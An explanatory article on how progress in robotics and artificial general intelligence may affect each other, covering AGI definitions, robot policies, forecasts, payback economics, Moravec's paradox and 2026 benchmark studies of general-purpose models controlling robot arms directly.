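# Robots and artificial general intelligence: how progress in each may affect the other

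## Robots, their control software and general AI: the basic terms

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under computer control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, about as well and at a competitive cost. Until about 2022, robot builders and chatbot makers used largely different methods. Since then, the software that moves robots has increasingly been built on the same language, image and video models, and in 2026 researchers used a general-purpose model to control robot arms directly. Progress in one field may speed up the other or have to wait for it, which affects how soon machines could do most physical work, including building more machines, and who would control them.

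A robot can have any shape, so an arm on a workbench, a driverless car, a drone and a humanoid all qualify. ISO's international standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, motor-driven mechanism "with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them, and it counts the control system as part of the robot. Some cases are hard to classify, which matters mainly when someone tries to count robots. *What is Robotics?*, a University of Illinois textbook chapter, discusses some of them. Few people would call a washing machine a robot, though it senses and acts under computer control. A surgical robot is still called a robot, though it has hardly any autonomy because a surgeon steers it.

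### Putting a cup on a shelf

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup from a table and put it on a shelf. It first needs sensors. Cameras show the cup and the shelf, and a position sensor in each joint gives the arm's pose. The University of Washington lecture slides *Introduction to Manipulation* add force and torque sensors, often at the wrist, and touch-sensitive skins on the gripper. An arm without these has to infer from camera images whether its grip is firm.

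An electric motor spins fast with little turning force (torque), but a robot arm's shoulder joint has to turn slowly with a lot of it. Asada's *Introduction to Robotics* gives the standard remedy, a gear reducer. With a gear ratio of $r$, the joint gets $r$ times the motor's torque, minus friction losses, at $1/r$ of its speed. According to the Washington slides, however, gearing spoils torque control, which makes it difficult to regulate how hard the arm pushes, so a geared arm can be excellent at moving to a position but poor at pressing gently.

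A low-level controller runs the motors. It repeatedly compares a target with the sensor readings and corrects the difference, using nested loops. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical interface. Each command to an arm contains a shift in metres, a rotation, a gripper setting between 0 and 1, and a cap on the number of control steps. The controller adds the shift to the measured starting position, moves the hand there in small increments, and rejects any step that the joints cannot make. It does not represent objects such as cups, and its checks do not rule out hitting surroundings such as a shelf or ensure that the gripper closes on anything.

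So something else has to supply the targets, and in robotics that something is the policy: the software that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. When the policy is a neural network, *DexWorldModel* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$a_{t:t+K-1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ stands for the camera images up to the current time $t$, $l$ for the instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") and $\pi_\theta$ for the network with its learned parameters $\theta$. The network outputs a probability distribution over movements, and the robot carries out a short sequence of $K$ movements before the network processes new images. In robotics, dexterity means skill in handling objects, especially when contact, force and touch matter. It depends on the policy, the hand and the hand's sensors.

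A task with one cup and one shelf needs no more than this, but "clear the table" also needs a planner, which breaks the job into steps. SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in April 2022, used a large language model as its planner. The model could work out that cleaning up a spill means fetching a rag and going to the spill (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). It could not move the arm, so other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into motion, and that turned out to be the bigger obstacle to getting things done in the real world.

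### How engineers make policies

The oldest way is to write the policy by hand. An engineer specifies the points the gripper passes through, and the arm repeats them. This works very well in a factory where the cup always stands in the same spot, but fails when somebody moves it. More flexible hand-built systems use model predictive control. At every step, the software searches for the sequence of movements with the best predicted outcome over a short horizon, carries out the first part, and searches again. Somebody still has to supply the predictive model, which is manageable for a rigid cup but much harder for a wet cloth.

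Imitation learning trains a robot on examples instead of programming its movements. A person operates the robot by remote control to put a cup on a shelf a few hundred times, while a computer records the images and movements. A neural network is then trained to assign high probability to what the person did in each situation. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) traces the method from its roots in control theory to deep networks and then to large language and vision models. The method's weakness is that the examples don't cover every situation. A small error can take the arm somewhere the operator never went, where the network has no example to follow, and recording more examples takes more hours of human work.

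Reinforcement learning in simulation needs no operator. The policy makes millions of attempts in a physics simulator, which gives a reward when the cup ends up on the shelf, and training makes the movements that led to the reward more likely. Each attempt takes few resources and breaks no cups. But simulated friction and contact differ from real friction and contact, so a policy can succeed in the simulator and fail on a real robot. Engineers therefore vary friction, weight and lighting at random during training, so that the policy does not depend on any one setting. Transfer from simulation to reality remains a problem, and *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives it particular attention among the field's challenges.

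A policy trained from scratch only on cups has no information about bananas. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are intended to fill such gaps with knowledge from the internet. Engineers take a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recorded robot movements. In 2023, Google researchers did this with 130,000 robot demonstrations to create RT-2, the first VLA. It took a camera image and a written request as input and produced numbers specifying the gripper's position and rotation. According to Williams, it generalized fairly well, but its largest and most capable version, with 55 billion parameters, needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. RT-2 represented movements as tokens, the units a language model uses to generate text. Some later VLAs, including Physical Intelligence's π series, add a separate component that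 generates smooth, continuous motion.

Researchers often point out two drawbacks of VLAs. The extra training on robot data may reduce the general understanding that made the original model attractive, as *World Action Agent* (2026) notes. A standard VLA also turns images directly into movements without predicting what those movements will do. *DexWorldModel* calls such systems "fundamentally reactive" and argues that this limits their planning.

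World-action models (WAMs) add the prediction. They are usually built on a model that generates video. Given a picture of the cup, a WAM predicts both how the scene will unfold (the hand closes, the cup rises) and the movements that would produce that result. WAMs have evolved quickly, according to *AR-WAM* (2026). Early ones generated full images and used much of their capacity on visual detail irrelevant to control, so newer ones predict a compressed summary of the scene. The paper also cites evidence that prediction helps mainly during training, and that the robot doesn't need to predict the future while it works. The boundary between WAMs and VLAs is also blurring. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) describes VLAs that generate future images to guide their actions. Zhou and colleagues point out that, for both kinds of model, success in an unfamiliar kitchen still depends on what the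 robot data covered.

In the newest arrangement, direct control, a general-purpose model chooses the robot's movements itself, without a separately trained policy. The low-level controller remains in place. The model needs a harness, which is a program around it that provides camera images, tools and a way to command the robot. Zhou and colleagues built a harness with five tools, which fetch current or earlier observations, supply an optional demonstration, move the arm, check whether the task is complete, and end the session.

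Harnesses make it harder to tell which part of a system deserves credit for its performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, observes that the intelligence people attribute to a model depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The problem is sharper in robotics, where many systems use a general model as the planner and a VLA underneath. When such a robot shelves the cup, the result alone does not show how much of the skill was general.

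### What counts as general AI

AGI has no agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compared five families of definitions and found that the same system can count as AGI under one but not another. The most important difference for robotics is whether a definition includes physical work.

Many definitions of AGI leave out physical ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They deliberately exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its actuators or sensors. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that grades AI systems by "levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) say that physical ability makes a system more general but "should not be considered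 a necessary prerequisite" for AGI.

Other definitions require a robot. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting site, is a common source for AGI dates. In late 2026, its roughly 1,900 forecasters put the arrival at April 2030. The criteria, which Manifold's copy of the question reproduces, include a long adversarial Turing test and exams in coding and general knowledge. The system must also show "general robotic capabilities" by assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable hardware and written instructions, though people who quote the date seldom mention this requirement.

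Cooking is the other favourite test for AGI. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) listed five tasks for AGI, including to "work as a competent cook in any old random kitchen". A system needed to complete only three of the five, so it could have passed without cooking. Gary Marcus made a new bet in December 2024 with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and this one had no cooking task. They explained that they did not want the outcome to depend on "unpredictable advances in hardware", or on robotics, to which Brundage had paid less attention.

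The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, it seems to include robots, because a great deal of paid work is physical. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant this, since the company had closed its robotics research division in 2021. That argument is weaker now, because Williams describes an OpenAI robotics employee having the company's newest model paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm in September 2026. The charter may also matter less now, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles put less weight on AGI.

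Even the word "cognitive" does not clearly separate mental from physical abilities. Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties, and one of them, the generation of outputs, includes motor control of "a body or robotic actuators". They mention touch only in passing. Small changes in wording can also change a forecast greatly. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116. These dates are probably outdated, but the 69-year gap between two similar-sounding descriptions is still a good reason to ask what a forecaster meant.

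The cognitive definition of AGI is more useful for studying how AGI and robots affect each other, because under it the claim "AGI will bring capable robots" could turn out to be false. If the definition also required cooking and assembly, the claim would be true by definition. *Physical AI* uses a separate term, "physical AGI", for AGI that includes such physical tasks.

### Three meanings of progress in robotics

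"Robotics" is also ambiguous, because people use it to mean what a robot can do in a test, what it does reliably at work, or how many robots exist.

Test results show that a robot can do something at least some of the time, under conditions that the testers chose. Those conditions matter a lot. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the same model succeeded in 76% of attempts on one simulated benchmark and 11% on another that demanded exact alignment. Passing Metaculus's Ferrari assembly test would also show only that a robot can do the task some of the time, since one successful assembly is enough.

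To be useful at work, a robot must produce the same result all day, at a useful speed and without supervision. A robot that shelves one cup a minute and succeeds 99% of the time will drop or misplace about five cups in an eight-hour shift. If a job has twenty steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the robot completes the whole job without an error only about two times in three. Software can often undo a mistake and try again, but a robot can't undo breaking a cup. *Physical AI* therefore treats the step from successful attempts to sustained output as a separate engineering subject, and discusses in turn how to detect failures, how to handle irreversible actions, and how to keep learning while the hardware drifts.

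The number of robots depends on factories, parts and orders, and on the definition used to count them. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) uses the ISO vocabulary for its statistics and defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator", which includes factory arms but not driverless cars. The number of robots can rise without any gain in skill, as when a car plant buys another hundred arms that repeat a fixed program, and a better policy can improve the skill of arms already installed.

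Definitions of AGI mostly concern what a system could do. Morris and colleagues explicitly state that a system can qualify by demonstrating the required abilities, without being deployed. Someone who predicts AGI and a billion robots for the same year is therefore making two predictions, one about a test result and one about how many robots will be manufactured. Evidence that a system will pass the test is not yet evidence that the robots will be built.

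## Four claims about robots and general AI advancing together

Forecasters who expect AGI and capable robots within the same few years usually believe that one will help bring about the other. That belief can take at least four forms, and someone can hold one without the rest.

1. Better general AI yields better robot control. The way to test this is to keep the robot, the tasks and the harness the same and change only the model. If success rises with the model's general ability, the claim gains support. If a much stronger model moves the arm no better, the claim is in trouble.
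2. General intelligence is out of reach without a body. A single system that met the cognitive definition of AGI without ever having learned from a body would refute this. Confirmation is harder, because bodiless systems could fail for other reasons. The best evidence would be a mental skill that no amount of text and video teaches but that practice with a robot does.
3. AI speeds up the work of building robots. Here the thing to measure is how long a team takes to get from an idea to a working robot or policy, with AI tools and without them. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes one such tool, ENPIRE, in which coding agents run physical trials and improve the robot's policy from the results. The claim would fail if the slow steps were ones that AI can't shorten, such as a long wait for gears.
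4. Robots speed up AI. They could do it through data, if models that learned from robots got better at other things too, or through labour, if robots put up data centres and chip factories faster than people do. If robot data improved only robots, and construction crews were never what held AI back, the claim would be false.

The four claims differ in which field influences the other. AI could improve robots through better control and faster engineering, but if those are the only effects, general AI could get years ahead of robotics and the two would not really be advancing together. If intelligence requires a body, slow progress in robotics would hold AI back. A feedback loop requires each field to influence the other.

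Even the claim about control needs more careful wording than it usually gets, because it may hold for direct control but be much weaker for models that engineers retrain on robot data. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested three Anthropic models in the same harness, and success on 120 simulated tasks ranged from 35.2% with the older Opus 4.5 to 82.8% with Opus 5.5. But *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned nine smaller vision-language models into VLAs and found that general ability was a poor predictor of how well the resulting policies worked.

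### What a correlation would leave open

Suppose someone plots AI test scores and robot test scores over ten years, and the two lines climb in step. All four claims could still be false. A toy model shows how:

$$A_t = a\,C_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad R_t = b\,C_t + \eta_t$$

Here $A_t$ is general AI ability in year $t$, $R_t$ is robot ability, $C_t$ is the chips, money and methods available to both fields, $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are unrelated fluctuations, and $a$ and $b$ are positive. If $C_t$ grows a lot, $A_t$ and $R_t$ will correlate almost perfectly, even though neither appears in the other's equation. In this model, if every chatbot lab shut tomorrow but the chips, money and methods kept coming, robots would improve exactly as before.

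This is plausible because the same graphics processors train chatbots and run robot simulators, and the same investors fund both. Several of the reasons Eric Jang (2026) gave in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* for thinking robots were about to improve quickly had little to do with chatbots. More companies are working on the problem, Chinese suppliers have made robots cheaper to build, and developers can now train on millions of hours of first-person video of people using their hands.

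Common causes are probably not the full explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues also trained some policies from scratch, without the general pretraining on images and text, and performance collapsed on two of their three simulated benchmarks. Those policies were still trained with modern chips and methods but lacked the general knowledge, so that knowledge must have contributed to the pretrained policies' performance.

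Finding no correlation would not prove much either. If a model needs some threshold of spatial ability before it can move a robot arm usefully, robot scores could stay flat for years while AI scores rise, then jump.

### Jang's forecast

Jang had made his own common-cause argument in March 2024, when he led AI at the humanoid maker 1X. He argued that language-model teams and robot teams face the same engineering problems. Both have to store and search enormous logs, find out whether a model can handle a given situation, predict the results of an action, and get a system to improve from its own experience. Jang wrote that anyone who accepts this should expect "that disembodied AGI and robotic AGI happen at roughly the same time". He added that the hardware was ready.

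The inference is weaker than it looks, because two teams can face the same problem from very different starting points. In Jang's own comparison, language-model teams were running out of data, while robot teams had more video than they could process. He also described how much harder it is for robots to confirm that an action worked. A file moved by a program can be assumed to have arrived, but a robot that reaches for a light switch may be unable to detect whether it flipped the switch. The forecast also concerned only ability, not the number of robots. That number is a separate question because, as Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, robots are physical objects and can't be copied like software.

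By September 2026, Jang placed robotics in the "early days" of a steady climb that coding models had already been making for at least a year. He thought robots might go through a similar scale-up in 12 to 24 months. He expected the first two or three general-purpose home robots to be on the market in October 2027, able to tidy up and fold laundry but not to replace a person. By his own account, robots are behind, though the gap may be small enough that the forecast of "roughly the same time" still holds.

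Jang's reasons had also changed. In *Leaving 1X*, Jang (2026) gave much of the credit for progress to a few tools that generalize surprisingly well, including language models and video generators. This is closer to saying that general AI improves robots than that the two fields share the same problems. He had also once believed that home robots would need millions of hours of remote-controlled robot data from customers' houses, but he now thinks that broad human video can supply most of the learning and a small amount of robot data the rest. If he is right, the lag should be shorter than it seemed in 2024.

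### From remote work to robot work

Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AGI would itself bring capable robots, whatever else the two fields share. Binder is a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI can do every remote job.
2. Remote jobs include work that takes spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control.
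3. Machines under remote human control already do skilled physical work.
4. So AGI can run robots.

The opening premise is ambiguous because operating a robot from a distance is itself a remote job. People are paid to pilot submersibles from a ship, for example. If "every remote job" includes such work, the conclusion follows at once, but only because the definition of AGI already includes robot control, which also makes AGI harder to reach. If the phrase covers only desk work, AGI is easier to reach, but we then need some reason to think that desk skills carry over to robots. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which leaves out motor skills and touch, does not provide one by itself.

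Binder answers that desk work is more physical than it sounds, citing mechanical engineering and animation. These examples support part of his argument, since an engineer has to picture how parts fit and an animator has to know how a cup falls. But neither has to react in real time, because the engineer can stop to think and the animator can spend an afternoon on one second of film. Remote jobs that do require real-time reactions, like flying a drone, are mostly ones in which a person is already operating a robot.

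The premise about remotely operated machines has the best evidence. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built undersea structures and performed surgery. Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable. These examples are good evidence that fairly crude hardware can do skilled work, though a human controls the hardware in every case.

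Perhaps, then, the operator supplies reflexes that an AI would lack. The operator contributes trained, automatic hand-eye coordination. A person who sees a cup tilt on a screen begins to correct it within a fraction of a second. The fastest human reflexes, such as the one that tightens a grip when a cup starts to slip, probably matter less than one might expect, because they depend on touch and many remote-controlled machines send the operator little or none of it.

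Current general-purpose models are nowhere near that. In Bagherieh and colleagues' real-world trials, Opus 5.5 controlled an arm directly and succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts. But a successful attempt took 280 seconds on average, and the model spent 211 of those reasoning while the arm was idle. That is fast enough to handle a cup standing on a table, but too slow to catch one that is tipping over.

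The best reply on Binder's behalf is that AGI could train a fast policy to supply the robot's reflexes instead of moving the arm itself, since a system that can do every remote job can do a robotics engineer's job. Bagherieh and colleagues similarly suggest using the slow model's experience to train compact ones. But the claim then becomes that robots would improve because AI does the engineering. That engineering takes physical trials and time, and the argument includes no estimate of how much time. In a longer version of the case, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder grants that current humanoids may lack dexterity and intelligence, and calls both problems "straightforwardly solvable" given advanced AI, though he offers little evidence for this.

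He has another way to make the problem smaller. Factory work requires dexterity partly because people designed factories for workers with hands. A robot doesn't have to grip a drill and squeeze its trigger if an engineer can bolt the drill to its arm. That should help a lot in a new factory, but much less in somebody's kitchen.

### Six weeks to pay for a robot

Binder also argues that robot labour would be cheap. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it has to work 1,000 hours to earn back its price. Around the clock, that takes 42 days, or six weeks. A more general version of the sum is

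$$T = \frac{P}{wq - c}$$

where $T$ is the number of working hours needed, $P$ the robot's price, $w$ the hourly cost of a human worker, $q$ the share of a person's hourly work that the robot gets done, and $c$ the hourly cost of running it, including power, repairs, computing and supervision. Binder's figure sets $q = 1$ and $c = 0$. Changing one or two assumptions at a time gives very different results:

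| Assumption | Working hours | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's figures | 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| The robot costs $300,000 | 10,000 | 14 months |
| The robot works 2,000 hours a year, like a person | 1,000 | 6 months |
| The robot does a tenth of a person's work per hour | 10,000 | 14 months |
| The robot does half a person's work, and one $30-an-hour supervisor watches two robots | No payback | Never |

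Price matters less than one might expect. Binder notes that Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000, though in his longer version he puts current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $300,000, a robot that replaced a worker around the clock would pay for itself in little over a year, and many factory owners would buy one.

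The result depends on the assumption that the robot does as much work as a person in every hour of the day, with almost no supervision. In the last row of the table, supervision costs as much as the robot's work is worth, so even a free robot would save its owner nothing. Slowness also reduces the savings. If a person needed 28 seconds for a task that takes the robot 280, the robot would do a tenth of the work. If the person's work were worth $30 an hour, the robot's would be worth $3 an hour before running costs.

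Computing is one of those costs, which Binder's longer version estimates separately. Its central estimate is that matching a human brain takes $10^{15}$ operations per second, with a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. At that rate, a $425,000 server could run about thirty robots around the clock, adding about $14,000 per robot and lengthening the payback period from six weeks to about nine. If matching a brain took a hundred times as many operations, the computing would cost far more than the robot.

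*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a $100,000 humanoid would pay for itself in about six months. This is not independent support, because it also assumes a robot that can do the job almost continuously. Both estimates also use today's wages. The first robots would earn those wages, but once millions of robots compete for the same work, its price should fall and later buyers would wait longer to recover their money. The payback estimates are a good guide to how eagerly people would buy capable robots, but they are not evidence that AGI would make robots capable.

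### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists have long had reason to doubt that mental ability carries over to physical skill. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

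Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains extremely good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People misjudge the difficulty because nearly everybody can pick up a cup but few can play chess well.

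Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, put rough numbers on this. From a comparison with the human retina, he estimated that it would take ten trillion operations per second to match a whole brain. Ordinary computers of the time were, in his estimate, a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. His university had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but robotics could offer only an unreliable machine for moving the pieces. (In one of Bagherieh and colleagues' 2026 demonstrations, a general-purpose model won a chess game with a robot arm and then put the pieces away in drawers.)

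Many people cite the paradox as a reason to think that robots will stay clumsy. Moravec himself thought they would catch up. If physical skills need $\kappa$ times as much computing as mental ones, and affordable computing grows at a rate $g$, then the physical skills arrive later by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln \kappa}{g}$$

Moravec reckoned that computing improved a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold deficit would take forty years to close, or until about 2031. He said "less than fifty years". Such estimates depend heavily on their inputs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents an illustrative economic model in which the cognitive task is automated after about 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92. If costs fell tenfold a year, roughly the recent rate that Bagherieh and colleagues cite for a fixed level of AI capability, a millionfold gap would close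 in six years. All of these figures assume that computing is what robots lack, but cheaper chips alone would not give them a sense of touch.

So the paradox predicts that mental work will come before physical work, but not how long before. Moravec's account of the route was also wrong, or at least incomplete. He expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robotics, which would build up from animal-like skills, with reasoning programs added later. The models that controlled robot arms in 2026 had learned mostly from text and images before they were used to control robots.

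*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) offers a more careful version. The human genome, with about 3 billion base pairs, is far too small to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution must therefore have improved how the brain learns, and the eyes and hands it learns through, instead of storing finished skills. On this view, AI can make up for a worse learning method with far more data, which it had for language but mostly lacked for movement. Erdil expects software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He argues that working in person doesn't in itself make a job hard to automate, and he doesn't count teachers and pharmacists among the difficult cases.

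Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) rejects the paradox entirely. He argues that nobody has tested it, and that it seems true only because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they show an inverse pattern. This is a strong objection to the paradox as a general law, but a weaker one to the narrower comparison between desk work and manual work, which doesn't depend on a sample of all possible tasks. His example of computer vision is more worrying for anyone who relies on a long delay, because object recognition was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning on graphics processors suddenly improved it around 2012.

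Moravec's ordering also matters for Binder's opening premise. If quick, skilled movement is among the last things AI learns, then a system that can do *every* remote job, including the submersible pilot's, will arrive later than one that can do all the desk jobs. Even if Binder is right that a system that can do every remote job can run robots, there could still be several years in which AI does most office work while robots remain too slow or unreliable for most physical work.

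## General-purpose models that control robots directly

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it advertised the model for computer work. The demonstrations included formatting legal documents and making 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. According to Williams, the 3D models made people wonder whether such good spatial reasoning would work on a robot, and the following week an OpenAI employee posted the video of Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge. Using that reasoning on a robot is close to the transfer that Binder's argument relies on, from desk skills such as mechanical drawing to physical ones. By the end of November, several research groups had measured how well such skills transfer to robots.

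### A banana in eight turns

In direct control, the model repeatedly looks at the scene, decides where the robot's hand should go, and waits while the arm moves. Bagherieh and colleagues at Apple published a record of one simulated run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had to put a banana in a bowl. Their harness, AMP1, gives the model a Python interpreter. In each turn, the model writes a short program, and the harness runs it and returns the results and any images the program requested.

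The model starts without a picture of the scene. Its first program fetches the instruction, two camera views and a list of the objects that the harness has detected. Its second fits a box around the banana's measured points. The centre of a curved banana can lie outside the fruit, so the model grips at the point on the banana nearest the centre and turns the fingers to close across the narrow side. It previews the movement, and a collision check shows that the gripper would touch both the banana and the table. The model allows the contact with the banana, since it is about to grasp it, and raises the grip slightly to clear the table. The arm first moves in the fourth turn.

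The wrist camera now shows the banana between the open fingers, so the model closes them and lifts. The gripper's sensor reads 0 when the fingers are fully open and 1 when fully closed. During the lift, the reading rises from 0.28 to 0.55 as the fingers close further, which the model interprets as the banana slipping or rotating. The model locates the bowl again, estimates that the banana hangs about 7 cm below the gripper, carries it high enough to clear the rim, lowers it and lets go.

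What the model sends to the arm is a list of waypoints. Each waypoint $w_i = (T_i, t_i, g_i)$ contains a position and orientation for the gripper, $T_i$, an arrival time, $t_i$, and a command to open or close, $g_i$. Between two waypoints, the harness moves the gripper's position $p$ along a straight line:

$$p(t) = p_{i-1} + \sigma(u)\,(p_i - p_{i-1}), \qquad u = \frac{t - t_{i-1}}{t_i - t_{i-1}}$$

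Here $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, which makes the arm start and stop gently. A standard calculation called inverse kinematics then finds the joint angles for every instant. The harness rejects movements that are beyond the arm's reach or would turn a joint too fast, and it returns the reason to the model. The model has to choose the grip and avoid obstacles itself. It receives no new observations until the arm has finished, so it can't correct a movement partway through.

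### Apple's results

The main simulated test in the Apple study was RoboLab-120, a set of 120 tabletop tasks that the chipmaker NVIDIA maintains. AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of 1,200 attempts with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and in 82.8% with Opus 5.5, although neither model had any demonstrations or practice. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the best VLA scored 49.2% and the best WAM 42.9%.

Some of the conditions helped the general-purpose models. The simulator pauses while the model thinks, so slow reasoning isn't penalized. AMP1 also received perfect depth measurements and exact camera positions, while most VLAs and WAMs use only ordinary images. However, Opus 5.5 still succeeded in 75.8% of attempts with only images, so depth doesn't explain the gap. The gap was larger when the instructions were vague. FLUX 3 Action, the leading WAM, fell from 42.9% to 28.4%, while Gemini 4 Argon fell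 only from 85.6% to 84.0%.

The Apple team also examined every failure. They attributed 121 of Gemini 4 Argon's 173 failures to defects in the benchmark. Some objects were too wide for the gripper. In one task, the instruction was to put cartons on a closed box, but the scoring program checked whether they were inside it. On the 95 tasks without such defects, the success rate was 96.2%, which leaves little room for better models to show improvement on RoboLab-120.

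Tests on real robots are more convincing. The team set 12 tasks on three copies of the same arm, and each system attempted each task nine times. Opus 5.5 in AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts, FLUX 3 Action in 49, and π0.5, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence, in 30. The table lists some of the tasks, with the average time of a successful attempt.

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | Opus 5.5 in AMP1 |
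|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cube and the banana in the bowl | 9 of 9, 26 s | 9 of 9, 30 s | 9 of 9, 182 s |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in the right bin | 3 of 9, 143 s | 2 of 9, 79 s | 9 of 9, 403 s |
| Put the bowl (upside down at the start) on the plate | 2 of 9, 92 s | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9, 484 s |
| Push four cubes into a straight row with a spatula | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9, 601 s |
| All 12 tasks | 30 of 108, 62 s | 49 of 108, 44 s | 104 of 108, 280 s |

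On the easy task in the first row, the trained policies did as well as Opus 5.5 and were about six times faster. They struggled when they had to work something out, such as how to pick up a bowl with no edge to grip or which objects count as tools, and both sometimes picked up the hammer by mistake. Opus 5.5 was slow mainly because it paused for long periods to reason. Its arm moved for only 69 of the 280 seconds it took on average.

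According to the study's abstract, FLUX failed 15 times as often as Opus 5.5, and π0.5 failed 20 times as often. Those ratios depend on a difference in the rules. When an arm hit something hard enough for its controller to stop it, Opus 5.5 was allowed to clear the error and continue, but the trained policies' attempts ended there. When the Apple team held Opus 5.5 to the same rule, it succeeded in 94 of 108 attempts. FLUX still failed roughly four times as often, and π0.5 roughly six times as often.

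AMP1 has no built-in routines for grasping or pushing, so the model has to devise its own, and some are quite clever. It couldn't grip an upside-down bowl on a bin, so in one attempt it slid a plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. When a mustard bottle stood 4 cm out of reach, it used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle towards itself. When the arm missed its target, Opus 5.5 compared the gripper's actual position with the commanded one, worked out that the camera calibration was wrong, and corrected for the error from then on.

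Practice helped a great deal on a harder benchmark, RoboDojo, which has 42 simulated tasks for two arms. Opus 5.5 began with 26.4% and reached 84.1% after up to 48 practice attempts per task, against 68.9% for the best entry on the public leaderboard. Nobody retrained the model. After each round it learned only which attempts had succeeded, compared the recordings, and updated a folder of notes and code that it could read the next time. In a mahjong task, for example, it had to stand a tile at the end of a row, and it wasn't told that the tile had to be the right way up. By comparing a failed attempt with a successful one, it noticed that the red symbol was at the top in one and at the bottom in the other. Success on new layouts rose from 10% to 100%. (The team ran the practice five times per task and kept the best run, choosing it on separate layouts, so one round of practice would probably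 give a somewhat lower figure.)

The notes also helped other models. Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, reached 19.8% with notes from its own practice and 42.7% with Opus 5.5's. When Opus 5.5 tried each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, its success rate across all of them rose to 57.6%. Much of what it wrote down, such as the arms' limits and how to judge distance without a depth sensor, was about the robot rather than the particular task.

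### One harness, thirteen models

The Apple study is also the best available test of whether better general AI yields better robot control. It compared 13 models using the same harness, arm and 120 RoboLab tasks. Scores ranged from 12.8% for a small open-weight Qwen model to 85.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. Among Anthropic's models, the older flagship Opus 4.5 scored 35.2%, Haiku 5.5 scored 51.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.8%. With 1,200 attempts per model, chance accounts for only two or three points either way.

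Haiku 5.5 is the cheap model of its generation, with a list price per input token one-fiftieth of Opus 4.5's, but it was considerably better than Opus 4.5 at moving the arm. Improvements between the two generations mattered more than whether the model was a flagship.

Newer models may do better simply because they saw more robot recordings in training. Outsiders can't rule this out, because AI companies publish little about their training data, and 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) describes an OpenAI laboratory in San Francisco where about 100 people collected robot data. But the Apple team also varied how much each model reasoned before acting, which doesn't change what the model learned in training. More reasoning raised the success rate of Opus 5.5 by 14.6 percentage points and that of the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 by 17.2. Gemini 4 Argon gained only 2.3, partly because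 its success rate was already close to the maximum. Robot recordings can't explain why the same model does better when it reasons for longer, though they could still explain part of the difference between models.

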